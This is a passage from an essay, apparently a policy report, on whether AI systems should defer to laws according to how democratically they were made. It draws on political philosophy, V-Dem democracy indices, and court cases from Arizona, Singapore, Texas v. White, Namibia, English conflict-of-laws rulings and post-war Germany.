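The theorem doesn't require elections. Seven competent officials who think for themselves can be right more often than a much larger assembly of ordinary voters, so an unelected committee could in principle earn deference. In practice, one-party states make independent judgement difficult. Officials who could lose their careers for disagreeing with the leader have good reason to copy him, and the group is then right no more often than he is. Elected legislators copy their leaders too, as the figure for the five blocs suggests, but they can usually vote against them without risking imprisonment.

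Independent judgement may also become rarer in democracies. According to *Superintelligence and Law*, AI agents can already draft legislation. If most legislators took advice from the same model, their votes would provide little more evidence than one opinion. A million copies of a chatbot that agree about abortion likewise provide no more evidence than one copy, so a developer can't use Condorcet's theorem to justify overruling a legislature either.

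The theorem is also hard to apply to moral disputes such as abortion. In 2018 about two-thirds of Irish voters chose to remove a near-total ban on abortion from their constitution, and the Texas legislature has since passed one. If there is a single right answer, at least one of those majorities got it wrong. If voters share a prejudice against a minority, each may be less likely than chance to judge correctly, in which case adding voters makes a mistake more likely. Collective judgement is therefore a modest reason to take an elected legislature seriously, mostly on questions where voters have relevant experience, such as whether a local school policy is working.

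### Coordination and a final answer

Sweden moved traffic from the left side of the road to the right in September 1967, although about 83% of voters in a 1955 referendum had wanted to stay on the left. On the morning of the change, every driver had an overwhelming reason to obey, whatever they thought of parliament's treatment of the referendum, because all the other drivers were about to switch. A military government could have created the same reason by ordering the same change.

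Many laws work at least partly like this, including those on land registers, contract deadlines and air traffic. An AI that steers a car or files a deed in Dubai should follow the local rule, even if it could design a better one. People also need some way to end disputes that argument can't resolve. Thomas Hobbes thought the need for peace was great enough to justify obeying almost any ruler who could keep it. Even someone who doesn't go that far can accept that two neighbours are better off with an imperfect boundary rule than with an endless dispute.

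This reason is only as strong as other people's need to rely on the rule. If the student in Pakistan reads the main criticisms of a religious text, he doesn't upset anyone's plans the way a driver on the wrong side of the road does. Such criticism sometimes starts riots, but a government that objects on those grounds is concerned with violence rather than coordination. Marriage law is a mixed case. Banks, hospitals and courts need to know who is married, so an AI should tell the two men that officials in Dubai will not treat them as spouses. But coordination gives the AI no reason to stop planning their wedding in Amsterdam, because nobody in Dubai relies on it to stop.

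### Raz and the use of authority

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz described the service conception of authority in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). On this view, a government has authority over someone if following its directives would help that person act on the reasons they already have better than working things out alone would. For example, most food sellers have reason not to poison their customers but have no laboratory to test the food. If a ministry sets a sound food-safety limit, they do better to follow it than to guess. They should then let the limit replace their own estimate of the risk, because weighing both would defeat the purpose of relying on the ministry.

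On Raz's account, a food ministry's authority depends on its competence, whether it serves a monarch or an elected parliament. Authority also varies by person and subject. An expert pharmacologist, in one of Raz's examples, may not be subject to the government's authority on the safety of drugs. In *Democratic Equality and Political Authority*, Viehoff uses the term "authority gaps" for cases where a law does not morally bind everyone it claims to bind. Viehoff suggests that a democratic state may have fewer gaps if a law's democratic origin sometimes creates a duty to obey.

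On Raz's account, a model that has more expertise in medicines than the ministry is in the pharmacologist's position, so the ministry's authority over the model's judgement shrinks as the model improves. Developers should be slow to rely on this, because users and regulators can't easily tell when a model is the better expert, and even an excellent pharmacologist has to label bottles the way other pharmacists expect.

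The service conception gives little support to the laws behind the four requests. A rule against discussing June 1989 does not help the user in Shanghai act on reasons she already has, other than her reason to avoid prison. Raz later added that authority is appropriate only where getting the right answer matters more than deciding for oneself. Many people think deciding for oneself matters more in religion, so the blasphemy law is a poor candidate for authority. But the service conception gives an AI about as much reason to defer to a Chinese limit on pesticide in rice as to a Dutch one, if the two countries' experts are equally good.

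### Fuller and the form of law

In *The Morality of Law* (1964), the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller gave a different reason to respect law. He described a king, Rex, who fails in eight ways to make law at all. To succeed, a ruler must make general rules, publish them, apply them only to the future, and make them clear, consistent and possible to obey. The rules must also stay reasonably stable, and officials must act on them as announced. A ruler who does all this gives people a fair chance to plan their lives, and Fuller thought citizens owed something in return.

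A monarch can meet all eight conditions without holding an election. H. L. A. Hart, Fuller's main opponent, replied that a ruler could also meet them while governing wickedly, since clear and public rules can be an efficient means of oppression. Fuller thought that tyrants usually prefer secrecy and vagueness, but Hart's point still limits how strongly this reason supports deference. A clear and public ban on same-sex weddings is easier to plan around than a vague one, but its clarity isn't a reason to help enforce it.

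Fuller's conditions are more useful for deciding when an AI should give a government's demand no weight as law. A published statute lets users see what the government forbids and lets a developer tell them why an answer is missing. Neither is possible if an official privately phones a company and tells it to block a phrase. The company may have to comply, but the call has none of the features for which Fuller thought law deserved respect. Vague offences are nearly as bad, because companies respond by blocking far more than any text requires.

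### Self-determination without elections

Some philosophers think outsiders should respect a people's laws even when the people did not elect their rulers. Michael Walzer defended this view in *The Moral Standing of States* (1980). He argued that foreigners should presume that a government fits the community it rules, since they rarely know enough about the community's history and loyalties to judge. Citizens may still rebel, and foreigners should drop the presumption when a government massacres, enslaves or expels its people, but not for ordinary repression.

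To illustrate the argument, Walzer imagined a repressive Algeria ruled by soldiers and clerics, and a Swedish government with a chemical that could turn every Algerian into a Swedish-style social democrat who felt no loss. He thought it would be wrong for the Swedes to put it in Algeria's water supply, because Algerians are entitled to work out their own politics. An AI that quietly steered millions of foreign users towards its developer's opinions would be doing something uncomfortably similar. Answering a user's question is quite different, because the user asked for the answer, can disagree with it and is one of the people whose self-determination is at stake.

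David Luban objected in the same year that Walzer had confused a nation with its state. A people may share a culture and a history without accepting a government that jails its critics, and foreigners who defer to that government side with it against some of its own people. This seems right about censorship. If Chinese citizens could freely discuss the Tiananmen killings and then chose to keep quiet about them, outsiders would have reason to respect that choice. But the ban prevents anyone from finding out what they would choose.

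John Rawls set a higher bar than Walzer for respecting a government. In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), he described "decent" hierarchical peoples, who do not elect their rulers by one person, one vote but still deserve equal standing among nations. Such a people is not aggressive and secures basic human rights, including life, freedom from slavery and a measure of religious freedom. Its rulers consult representatives of the society's groups, and officials must give dissenters serious answers. Rawls thought that the laws of such a people impose real moral duties on those who live there. His example was Kazanistan, an imaginary Muslim country that reserves high office for Muslims but lets followers of other religions practise without fear.

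The argument gives an AI some reason to defer to Kazanistan's laws on schooling or public holidays, but it applies only to governments that meet these conditions in practice. A state that executes people for blasphemy or imprisons them for asking about a massacre doesn't qualify. Rawls also excluded "benevolent absolutisms", which respect most human rights but give people no meaningful part in political decisions, from the well-ordered peoples. It is hard to name many real governments that are both unelected and as willing to listen as Kazanistan's.

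### Buchanan's case for requiring democracy

Allen Buchanan, in *Political Legitimacy and Democracy* (2002), thought Rawls's standard was too low. He asked what could justify some people making laws for others and forcing them to comply, if everyone is morally equal. Part of his answer was that the government must do a credible job of protecting basic human rights while respecting them itself. But many rulers could do that, so the governed can still ask why these particular people should have the power. Buchanan replied that where democratic institutions are feasible, only a government with democratic authorisation is legitimate. Where they are not yet feasible, protecting basic rights can be enough until they are.

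He separated this from the question of whether citizens owe the government obedience. A legitimate government is justified in making and enforcing laws, but people may have their own reasons to obey particular laws, and those reasons can survive under an illegitimate government. An AI should refuse to help someone break a dictator's law against murder because of the harm to the victim, not out of deference to the dictator.

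Critics have attacked Buchanan's view on several grounds. Richard Arneson, who values democracy only for its results, would accept an unelected government if it reliably protected people's rights better than any democracy could. Joshua Cohen argued in 2006 that a people can govern itself collectively without full democratic equality, as long as the political process represents its different interests, allows dissent and requires officials to explain their decisions. This is close to Rawls's position, and it means outsiders should tolerate arrangements they would reject at home. Others can challenge the word "feasible", since autocrats have often said their people are not ready to vote.

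Arneson's objection is sound in theory but justifies deference to few actual autocracies, because outsiders have little reason to trust the rights record of a government that can't be voted out or criticised. The worry about feasibility is more serious for a country coming out of civil war than for the Emirates, which are rich and well administered and could surely run an election. Cohen's objection is the hardest to answer. It suggests that deference should decrease gradually as consultation and dissent disappear, rather than end as soon as a government falls short of full democracy. This gradual version of Buchanan's view seems the most defensible for laws that settle contested moral questions.

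### The danger to the user

The remaining reason to pay attention to an undemocratic law is that the police may arrest the user. This is concern for the user rather than deference to the law, so it doesn't depend on elections, and it is often strongest under the worst governments. A warning about blasphemy charges could save the student's life, while a Dutch student asking the same question wouldn't need one.

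Withholding the answer for the student's own good has two problems. He may know the danger much better than the AI does, and may have decided that the answer is worth it. And if developers withheld information wherever users could go to prison for having it, the harshest governments would suppress the most information, and could suppress more by raising the penalty. An AI can usually avoid both problems by warning him first and letting him decide whether to continue. Withholding is easier to justify when the user can't make that decision, for instance because the answers go to a shared family account, or when the danger falls on someone who has not agreed to it.

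### Does the AI then rule in the lawmakers' place?

An AI that follows Texas law on pills but not Chinese law on history seems to be choosing which governments are legitimate. O'Keefe and colleagues complained that developers have no mandate to impose their values on users, and a developer seems to need an even larger mandate to decide which governments are legitimate. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* raises the related worry that AI systems could weaken the equal application of law and, in time, the rule of law by choosing which laws to follow.

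Following every law would not make the developer neutral, though, because having the AI obey whoever is in charge is itself a decision the developer makes. An AI that obeyed each government in its own territory would help whoever held power there, including a general who had just seized the capital, and it would be hard to call that leaving the choice to the people.

Declining to help a government also falls far short of governing, because the government's laws stay in force whatever a chatbot says. An AI that tells the user in Shanghai what happened in June 1989 is only refusing to censor. The objection is stronger when the AI acts in the world. An agent that shipped pills into Texas against a law passed by an elected legislature would defeat the law rather than just decline to enforce it. So a developer has more freedom to disregard a law about what the AI may say than one about what it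 may do.

These replies only partly answer the objection. A handful of companies would still be judging the legitimacy of governments on behalf of a very large number of people who did not appoint those companies. The companies can reduce the problem by publishing their criteria in advance, applying them equally to friendly and hostile governments, and judging a law mainly by how it was made rather than by whether they like it. They can't remove the problem, because checking a law against basic rights requires some judgement about its content, and someone must decide whether an election was fair.

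The table shows how each reason applies in three kinds of regime. None of the reasons supports hiding a law from the people who live under it. Only collective judgement could support adopting a law's moral verdict, because it is the only reason on which a vote counts as evidence of the right answer. But it is too weak to support this on contested moral questions.

| Reason | Elected legislature | Unelected rulers who consult and allow dissent | Unelected rulers who punish dissent | Responses it supports |
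|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal say | Strong, unless the law denies people equal rights | None | None | Refusing to assist forbidden acts |
| Collective judgement | Modest, if voters judge independently and better than chance | Modest, if officials are competent and independent | Very weak | Caution before assisting forbidden acts |
| Coordination and a final answer | Strong for rules that others rely on | Equally strong for the same rules | Equally strong for the same rules | Reporting the law; refusing to assist acts that disrupt a shared rule |
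| Raz's service conception | Depends on the lawmakers' expertise | Depends on the lawmakers' expertise | Depends on expertise; none for rules that only protect the rulers | Refusing to assist; occasionally withholding dangerous technical details |
| Fuller's form of law | Modest for clear, published rules | Modest for clear, published rules | Weak; none for secret or very vague orders | Reporting the law; a little added weight for refusing to assist |
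| Self-determination | Strong | Some | Little or none | Refusing to assist forbidden acts; not steering users' politics |
| Danger to the user (not deference) | Depends on the penalty | Depends on the penalty | Often very strong | Reporting and warning; rarely withholding |

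## How to tell whether a law was democratically enacted

People can ask an AI to respect a law on the grounds that they had an equal say in it only if they did have an equal say. A developer could check this by grading the government and giving all its laws the same standing, or by looking into the history of each law. These tests can give opposite results. In April 2024 the United States was a democracy by almost any measure, but that month Arizona's highest court revived an abortion ban that a territorial legislature had passed in 1864.

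### Grading the regime

The largest source of grades is Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a research project based at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden. According to *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026), more than 4,200 scholars and other country experts score over 600 features of political life, such as how hard a government tries to censor the media. A statistical model combines their scores and estimates the margin of error. V-Dem then builds indices that run from 0 to 1.

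V-Dem's Electoral Democracy Index has five components: clean elections, suffrage, elected officials, freedom of association and freedom of expression. Half of the index is a weighted average of the components and the other half is their product (Lührmann, Tannenberg and Lindberg, 2018, *Regimes of the World (RoW)*). The product limits how much several good scores can make up for one terrible score. For example, using equal weights for simplicity, a country that scores 0.9 on all five components has an index of about 0.75. If the government then silences the press and freedom of expression drops to 0.1, the average falls only to 0.74, but the product falls from 0.59 to 0.07 and the index falls to 0.40.

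Lührmann and colleagues use V-Dem's scores to sort countries into four types. The counts are for the end of 2025.

| Type | Main requirements | Countries | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal democracy | Those of an electoral democracy, plus the rule of law and strong checks on the government | 31 | Netherlands, Ireland |
| Electoral democracy | Free and fair multiparty elections, and an Electoral Democracy Index above 0.5 | 56 | United States |
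| Electoral autocracy | Multiparty elections that fall short of that standard | 57 | Pakistan, Singapore |
| Closed autocracy | No real multiparty elections for the chief executive or the legislature | 35 | China, United Arab Emirates |

That makes 87 democracies and 92 autocracies, and 74% of the world's people live in the autocracies.

The line between democracy and autocracy is less firm than these counts suggest. Lührmann and colleagues concede that any cut-off on a continuous scale is arbitrary, and four of V-Dem's five principal investigators say the same in a commentary printed with the 2026 report. Given the margin of error, 13 of the 87 democracies could be autocracies and 8 of the 92 autocracies could be democracies. Malaysia is just above the line and Mexico just below it, so an AI with a strict cut-off would defer to Malaysian law but not to Mexican law because of a difference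 that V-Dem can't reliably measure.

A democracy index is harder to use when a country's score changes. In 2025 the United States fell from 0.75 to 0.57 on V-Dem's Liberal Democracy Index, which adds checks on the government and civil liberties to the electoral score, and it dropped out of the top category, liberal democracy. The four researchers attributed the fall mostly to weaker media freedom and to Congress's failure to hold the president to account. V-Dem classifies whole countries, so an AI that deferred only to liberal democracies would have stopped deferring to the Texas abortion ban that year, although the Texas legislature had done nothing to cause the change. The scores can also be out of date, because experts reassess elections only in the years when a country holds them.

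Old laws raise the question of which year's grade to use. If it is the year of enactment, most American law would have trouble qualifying as democratically enacted, because Nord and colleagues date real democracy in the United States from 1965, when the Voting Rights Act prohibited racial discrimination in voting. Even that Act would fail a strict test, since the Congress that passed it was elected without the votes of most black people in the Deep South. If it is the current year, laws passed by an elected legislature would stop counting as democratic after a coup, and a dictator's laws would start counting once the country became a democracy.

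### Grading the law

One can instead ask who made the law, who could vote for them, whether opponents could speak and organise freely, and whether a later elected body chose to keep it.

Arizona's 1864 abortion ban does badly on the first two questions. William Howell, a New Yorker, drafted the territory's first legal code and copied much of it from California, including a ban on abortion except to save the mother's life (Los Angeles Times, *William Howell wrote Arizona’s 1864 abortion ban. He modeled it on California’s*, 2024). Women could not vote for the assembly that adopted the code. The code also barred black, Native American and Asian people from testifying for or against white people (Red Rock News, *New abortion ban claims 1864 statute overrides 2022 law*).

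But later legislatures kept the ban. The Arizona Supreme Court's *Planned Parenthood Ariz., Inc. v. Mayes* (2024) traces it through the codes of 1901, 1913 and 1928. A state court blocked the ban in 1973, after *Roe v. Wade* recognised a constitutional right to abortion, but the legislature put it back into the code in 1977 with its operative language unchanged. In March 2022 the legislature passed a ban on most abortions after 15 weeks, and three months later the US Supreme Court overruled *Roe*. *Mayes* held, by four votes to two, that the 15-week law had not displaced the older ban. Piatt and Goldsmith (2024), in *Planned Parenthood v. Hazelrigg*, note that the majority thought the legislature had meant to keep the old ban.

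Alliance Defending Freedom, a conservative Christian legal group that helped defend Arizona's 160-year-old abortion ban, welcomed the ruling in *AZ Supreme Court upholds state's pro-life law*, arguing that Arizonans had "repeatedly affirmed that law" through their elected representatives. Those representatives had affirmed it, but from 1973 until Roe v. Wade was overturned they risked nothing by keeping the ban, because prosecutors could not enforce it. Even the governor who had signed the state's 15-week law said that the ruling was "not the outcome I would have preferred", according to AZ Luminaria's *Abortion banned again as Arizona Supreme Court upholds 160-year-old law* (2024).

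Once doctors faced a real prospect of prison, the legislature quickly repealed the law. The House voted for repeal on April 24, 2024 and the Senate on May 1, about three weeks after the ruling, according to a later Arizona Supreme Court order. That November, voters added a right to abortion to the state constitution.

The fourth question should therefore be whether a legislature chosen by all adults kept the law when keeping it had consequences. Arizona's ban fails this test, while the Texas ban passes because Texas legislators have met several times since it took effect and have left it largely in place. During those three weeks in 2024, a chatbot should have told a woman in Phoenix that the ban was back and that enforcement was on hold, but it had little reason to treat the ban as something Arizonans had decided.

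### Section 377A in Singapore

Section 377A of Singapore's Penal Code punished "gross indecency" between men with up to two years in prison. The Legislative Council of the Straits Settlements, a British colonial body that the public did not elect, enacted it in 1938. According to the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Tan Seng Kee v Attorney-General and other appeals* (2022), when campaigners petitioned Parliament to repeal the section in 2007, members debated it at length but did not vote on the petition. The government kept the section as a symbol for the conservative majority and promised that the police would not proactively enforce it.

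Whether this counts as democratic approval depends on how free the opposition was. Singapore holds contested elections, but the People's Action Party has governed since 1959 and held 82 of the 84 elected seats at the time of the debate. An AI that relied on V-Dem's grade would give the 2007 decision no democratic weight. That seems too harsh, because members argued both sides in public and the government made a concession to the side that lost.

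Gay men then challenged the section in court. The Court of Appeal upheld it in Lim Meng Suang (2014), and Human Dignity Trust's *Singapore* reports that the judges refused to act as a "mini-legislature". In *New approaches to the constitutional guarantee of equality before the law*, Ong (2016) quotes the judges' warning against weighing "extra-legal considerations" and finds it somewhat circular, because legal matters are by definition whatever a court may consider.

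Singapore's courts have a test for individual laws. According to Yap's *Uncovering Originalism and Textualism in Singapore*, judges apply the presumption that a law is constitutional with full force to laws passed since independence, because an elected legislature can be assumed to have considered all views. By that reasoning, a colonial law from 1938 deserves a weaker presumption.

In Tan Seng Kee the court gave fuller reasons for leaving the section's future to Parliament. It reasoned that politicians can compromise, whereas one side has to lose a lawsuit. Judges who try to settle a moral dispute may harden it, as some people think the US Supreme Court did in Roe, and may lose the public's confidence. But the court said it would not defer on whether a law was constitutional. It also gave the government's promise legal force by holding the whole section unenforceable. IACL-AIDC Blog's *Singapore’s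 Law Banning “Gross Indecency” Between Men* calls the result "valid but unenforceable law".

Parliament repealed section 377A in November 2022. The judges had waited for the legislature to act, but they had also put it under some pressure, so the repeal is not a clear success for deference. Two months earlier, in the speech *Panel Discussion on Tan Seng Kee v AG, and Section 377A*, the law minister, Shanmugam (2022), asked whether the courts might strike the section down in a future case. The court could safely wait because it kept the power to act later. An AI that defers does not put this kind of pressure on anyone.

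The Arizona and Singapore cases don't settle how to treat the many old laws that no legislature has looked at for decades. A sensible approach is to count a legislature's silence as approval only where opponents of the law were free to press for repeal and the legislature had a real occasion to consider it. Counting all silence as approval would make every colonial statute democratic as soon as the country held an election. If silence never counted, even old laws against murder would not qualify as democratic, although an AI has other reasons to respect those.

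### China's claim to be a democracy

Both tests assume a definition of democracy, and China's government has its own. In its white paper *China: Democracy That Works* (State Council Information Office, 2021), it calls its system "whole-process people's democracy". According to the summary published by the Henan Provincial Government (2021), this system combines attention to process with attention to results, and direct with indirect democracy. Voters choose deputies to the lowest people's congresses, those deputies choose the next level, and so on up to the National People's Congress. Officials also consult the public on draft laws. In the white paper's preamble, the government argues that assessing every political system "against a single yardstick" is itself undemocratic.

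Critics object mainly that Chinese voters can't use any of this to remove the Communist Party. The Party controls who can stand for office, the other legal parties accept its leadership, and people who campaign against it risk prison. Lührmann and colleagues class one-party regimes as closed autocracies because their elections involve no real competition. The government's appeal to results has a related weakness, because nobody can tell how satisfied people are if complaining is dangerous.

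The white paper is right that there is more to democracy than voting, and V-Dem publishes separate indices for participation, deliberation and equality. But a developer doesn't have to settle the definition of democracy, because Waldron's argument for deference requires lawmakers whom citizens chose with equal votes and can vote out. Consultation doesn't meet that requirement. It supports a weaker case for respecting unelected governments that listen to their citizens, provided they also tolerate dissent.

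### Rules that no legislature voted on

Much of the law people live under never went to a vote in any legislature. Ministers set food standards and visa conditions, and the United Arab Emirates issues much of its federal law by decree. Nord and colleagues count 225 executive orders that President Trump signed in 2025, compared with 49 laws that Congress passed. This shows how much a president can do alone, though the comparison is rough because an executive order mainly instructs federal officials, while a statute can bind everyone.

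A rule made by the executive can have a democratic origin. The French ban on displaying Nazi items, which a French court applied to Yahoo in 2000, is a government decree because the French constitution leaves minor offences to the government. Deputies who disliked the decree could have voted the government out, and voters could have replaced the deputies. A developer assessing a ministry's rule can check whether an elected legislature gave the ministry the power to make it and could take that power back, and whether courts can stop the ministry from exceeding that power.

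Some executive rules fail this check even in a democracy. In March 2025 Trump ordered that people show proof of citizenship when registering to vote. Congress had not approved this, and federal courts blocked many of the order's provisions. An AI should tell a user that such an order exists and where it stands in the courts, but it should not give the order the weight of a statute merely because voters elected the president who signed it.

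In a closed autocracy, it matters much less whether a legislature or a ministry made the rules. Ministries issued China's rules for generative AI, but the rules would have been no more democratic if the National People's Congress had passed them.

### Whether a developer could apply the tests fairly

The regime test is easy to apply consistently. V-Dem's data are public, the developer doesn't choose the grades, and friendly and hostile governments go through the same procedure. A developer can also reduce the problem of cut-offs by letting deference rise and fall gradually with the score and ignoring changes within the margin of error. In 2025 it could have ignored nearly all changes, since the four researchers found no statistically significant change on the Liberal Democracy Index in 175 of 179 countries.

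Grading individual laws is more accurate than grading regimes, but much harder to do consistently. A language model can trace a statute's history in minutes, but someone has to decide whether Arizona's 1977 recodification counts as a choice by the legislature. If the model decides afresh in each conversation, two users in the same city may get different answers. It would be better for the developer to examine a limited number of disputed laws in advance, publish its reasons, and use the regime's grade as a starting point for all other laws.

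Governments will complain of political bias whichever test a developer uses. V-Dem is run from Sweden, and Our World in Data's *The “Regimes of the World” data* lists the Swedish Research Council and the European Commission among V-Dem's funders. V-Dem can answer that 61% of its experts were born in or live in the main country they score. That is unlikely to satisfy India, which V-Dem classes as an electoral autocracy although hundreds of millions of Indians vote. An American developer would also face complaints at home, because V-Dem's 2026 report accuses a sitting president of dismantling democracy. Four of V-Dem's principal investigators consider some of the report's language inflated.

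Comparing several indices would help. Lührmann and colleagues found that other datasets disagreed with theirs in about 7% to 12% of cases, counting each country in each year as one case. This agreement doesn't prove that the indices are fair, because the researchers behind them share many assumptions about what democracy is. But it suggests that the charge of bias is strongest for countries near the middle of the scale, where a gradual test makes the grade matter least.

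### One rule for all regimes

For some purposes, a developer should treat all enacted law alike and so avoid grading governments. An AI can report every country's law and warn every user of danger without knowing whether the lawmakers were elected.

A single rule works less well for refusals. France bans the display of Nazi memorabilia, and China bans discussion of the killings of June 1989. An AI that enforced both bans would be censoring for the Chinese state, while one that ignored both would disregard a decision that French voters have had many chances to reverse. To treat the bans differently, the developer has to consider either how each government came to make its rule or whether the rule is a good one. An unelected company can more easily defend judging how a rule was made than whether it is good, even if the company's measure of democracy is crude.

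## How courts treat the laws of oppressive and unrecognised regimes

People who live under the worst governments still marry, inherit and sell houses under those governments' laws. If an AI gave such laws no weight because nobody elected the lawmakers, it would have to treat a married couple as single and a homeowner as a squatter. Judges have faced this problem since at least the American Civil War, and they have mostly upheld some of a regime's laws and rejected others.

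### Texas after the Civil War

The U.S. Supreme Court case *Texas v. White* (1869) arose from a dispute over bonds. In 1851 the United States gave Texas $5 million in bonds to settle a boundary claim, and some were still in the state treasury when Texas seceded in 1861. In January 1865, with the war nearly lost, a Texas military board agreed to sell 211 of them to two men, White and Chiles, who promised medicines and cotton cards (hand tools for combing cotton before spinning) in return. After the war, a restored state government sued to get the bonds back.

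The justices had to decide whether a legislature in rebellion could make valid law. They held that secession was void and the legislature unlawful, but accepted that Texas had had no other working government. They therefore treated acts "necessary to peace and good order among citizens" as generally valid if a lawful government could have made them, and gave as examples laws on marriage, inheritance, property transfers and compensation for injuries. Acts that supported the rebellion, or aimed "to defeat the just rights of citizens", were generally void.

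The justices held the bond sale void. Some defendants argued that medicines and cotton cards were innocent goods, but the justices replied that the board existed to wage war, so a contract to supply it aided the war. They also gave no effect to an apparently routine 1862 statute that let bonds be sold without the governor's signature, because they concluded that the rebels had passed it to hide where the bonds came from. What the justices wrote about marriages did not decide the case, since only the sale was in dispute, but later courts relied on it.

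Texans had approved secession by 34,794 votes to 11,235, but the justices gave that result no weight. The vote was a poor example of democracy, since about three in ten Texans were slaves and couldn't vote. But the justices judged each act by its purpose, and they didn't consider who had voted for the marriage laws either.

### Namibia and northern Cyprus

South Africa governed Namibia, then called South West Africa, under a mandate from the League of Nations. The United Nations ended the mandate in 1966, but South Africa stayed, and in 1970 the Security Council declared its presence illegal. At the Council's request, the International Court of Justice (1971) advised that UN members must not recognise the administration or support it. They also had to avoid economic dealings with South Africa over Namibia that "may entrench its authority over the Territory".

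The judges then made an exception to the rule that South Africa's official acts in Namibia were invalid. Other states should still accept some of them, such as the registration of births, deaths and marriages, because ignoring these would only hurt the people who lived there. Refusing to recognise South Africa's rule was meant to put pressure on South Africa, and leaving a Namibian child without a valid birth certificate would not do that.

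The International Court of Justice judged apartheid itself much more harshly. South Africa offered evidence that it had separated the races in good faith, for everyone's benefit, but the court declined to hear it. The laws were public, and they restricted where people could live, work and study because of their race. The court held that this was enough to make them a "flagrant violation" of the UN Charter, whatever the government had intended.

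The European Court of Human Rights relied on the Namibia exception thirty years later, in Cyprus v. Turkey (2001). Turkey's army has held northern Cyprus since 1974, and only Turkey recognises the republic declared there in 1983. The court normally hears a complaint only after the people affected have tried the local courts. Cyprus argued that Greek Cypriots in the north did not need to try them first, because an unlawful regime's courts were unlawful too.

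The European Court of Human Rights ruled by ten votes to seven that residents of northern Cyprus had to use the local courts where these offered a real chance of redress. The majority reasoned that life in the territory goes on and that people there are better off with courts than without them. It also found a contradiction in Cyprus's case, which blamed Turkey for giving people no remedy while arguing that any remedy would be void. The majority denied that its ruling made the regime legitimate. In an earlier case, the same court had refused to give legal effect to an article of the regime's constitution that took a displaced woman's land without compensation.

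### The public policy exception

A court that applies foreign law usually doesn't ask whether the law is just. In 1918 the Soviet government nationalised Russia's sawmills, seized a company's stock of timber and later sold some of it to buyers who brought it to England. The company sued for the timber and lost in Luther v. Sagor (1921). One judge remarked that a country that took more than half of some people's income in tax could hardly call the Soviet system of property immoral.

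Courts can refuse to apply a foreign law under the public policy exception, but the sawmill case shows that unfairness alone is not enough. Two later English cases went beyond that limit.

The House of Lords case *Oppenheimer v. Cattermole* (1975) concerned income tax on a German pension. Meier Oppenheimer, a Jewish teacher from Bavaria, was briefly held in a concentration camp before escaping to England in 1939. He became British in 1948 and received the pension from 1953. Under a tax treaty, Britain could not tax the pension if he was also still German. But a 1941 Nazi decree had stripped Jews living abroad of their German citizenship and confiscated their property. If English courts recognised the decree, Oppenheimer owed the tax.

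Lord Cross would have refused to recognise the decree. He thought that a judge should be "very slow" to reject another state's law, since the judge may not understand the circumstances and may embarrass the government. But he considered this decree, which singled people out by race and took their citizenship and any property the state could seize, "so grave an infringement of human rights" that it should not count as law at all. Lord Salmon agreed, and Lord Hodson preferred Cross's approach. Lord Pearson would have recognised the decree, and Lord Hailsham left the question open.

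The Lords' views on the decree did not decide the case. The Lords ruled unanimously against Oppenheimer because West Germany's 1949 constitution had already dealt with the decree. The constitution did not treat exiles as German unless they moved back or applied, and Oppenheimer had applied too late.

The two judges who held back had a fair point, because many of the people the Nazis had expelled did not want to be German, and an English court that ignored the decree could force German nationality on them. Hailsham cited an American wartime case in which rejecting Nazi law could have led to a refugee being interned as an enemy. Cross replied that a law can't be valid for some victims and invalid for others. The German constitution had a better answer than either, because it let each exile choose whether to be German.

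In Kuwait Airways v. Iraqi Airways, the English courts refused to apply a foreign decree, and the refusal affected the result. Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990 and seized ten of Kuwait Airways' aircraft. It then declared Kuwait part of its territory and issued a decree dissolving the airline and giving its assets to Iraqi Airways. When Kuwait Airways sued in London, Iraqi Airways argued that the decree had made it the owner. The aircraft were in Iraq at the time, and English courts normally decide who owns a thing under the law of the place where it is.

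Britain's highest court rejected the argument in 2002, with one judge dissenting. The decree was part of an attempt to abolish a neighbouring state, which the UN Charter forbids, and the Security Council had told all states not to recognise the annexation. According to the official summary of the ruling, quoted in *Public policy und die Wirkungen des Völkerrechts im englischen internationalen Privatrecht*, English judges may consider international law where the standard is "clear and manageable". The ruling extended the exception, which already covered persecution, to gross breaches of international law.

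In 2021, the UK Supreme Court confirmed in *"Maduro Board" of the Central Bank of Venezuela v "Guaidó Board"* that courts will not question a foreign state's laws on what happens in its own territory, unless those laws gravely infringe human rights, break clearly established international law or offend English public policy. Two rival boards claimed to represent Venezuela's central bank. The court treated Juan Guaidó as president because the British government did, although Nicolás Maduro had kept control of the country. An AI company with users everywhere has no foreign ministry to decide which government it should recognise.

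### Radbruch's formula and Hart's objection

German judges had to deal with Nazi law as the past law of their own country. Many used an idea from Gustav Radbruch, a legal philosopher and former justice minister whom the Nazis had dismissed from his university post. In a 1946 essay, he argued that enacted law normally takes priority even when it is unjust, because people need to know what the law is, but that it loses this priority when its conflict with justice becomes intolerable. He also argued that a statute was never law if the lawmakers deliberately refused to treat people as equals.

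Radbruch's formula sets a high bar for disregarding a law. He thought judges should apply many unjust laws, and he accepted that nobody could draw a sharp line around the intolerable ones. Germany's Constitutional Court used very similar language in a 1968 ruling, quoted by the House of Lords, which held that the 1941 citizenship decree was "to so intolerable a degree irreconcilable with justice" that it had been void from the start.

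H. L. A. Hart attacked the idea that a wicked statute is not law in a lecture at Harvard in 1957, published the next year. He discussed a German woman who wanted to be rid of her husband and reported him in 1944 for insulting Hitler. A court sentenced him to death, though the army sent him to the front instead. After the war, another court convicted her of unlawfully depriving him of his liberty. Hart had read a misleading report of that ruling, but his argument doesn't depend on the details. He thought people should be able to say that a statute is law but too evil to obey. He also thought that a country that wants to punish someone for an act that was legal at the time should pass a retroactive statute and admit that it is sacrificing one principle to another, rather than hide the sacrifice by calling the old statute void.

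Radbruch and Hart agreed that nobody ought to carry out such a law, so for an AI their dispute mostly affects what it tells people. Hart's way of speaking is safer here, because an AI that told a Jewish woman in 1941 that the decree was not law could leave her believing that officials would not enforce it. The AI should tell her that the decree is in force and refuse to help anyone apply it. Radbruch's formula is more useful for deciding when to refuse.

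### The East German border guards

On 1 December 1984, two East German guards shot 20-year-old Michael Schmidt as he tried to climb the Berlin Wall on a ladder. A statute let guards shoot to prevent serious crimes, and East German officials counted many escapes as serious crimes. After reunification, German courts convicted the guards and gave them suspended sentences. The Federal Court of Justice upheld the convictions in 1992. The judges applied Radbruch's formula, although they acknowledged that killings at the border were not comparable to Nazi mass murder. They also noted that East Germany had ratified a human rights treaty protecting life and the freedom to leave one's country.

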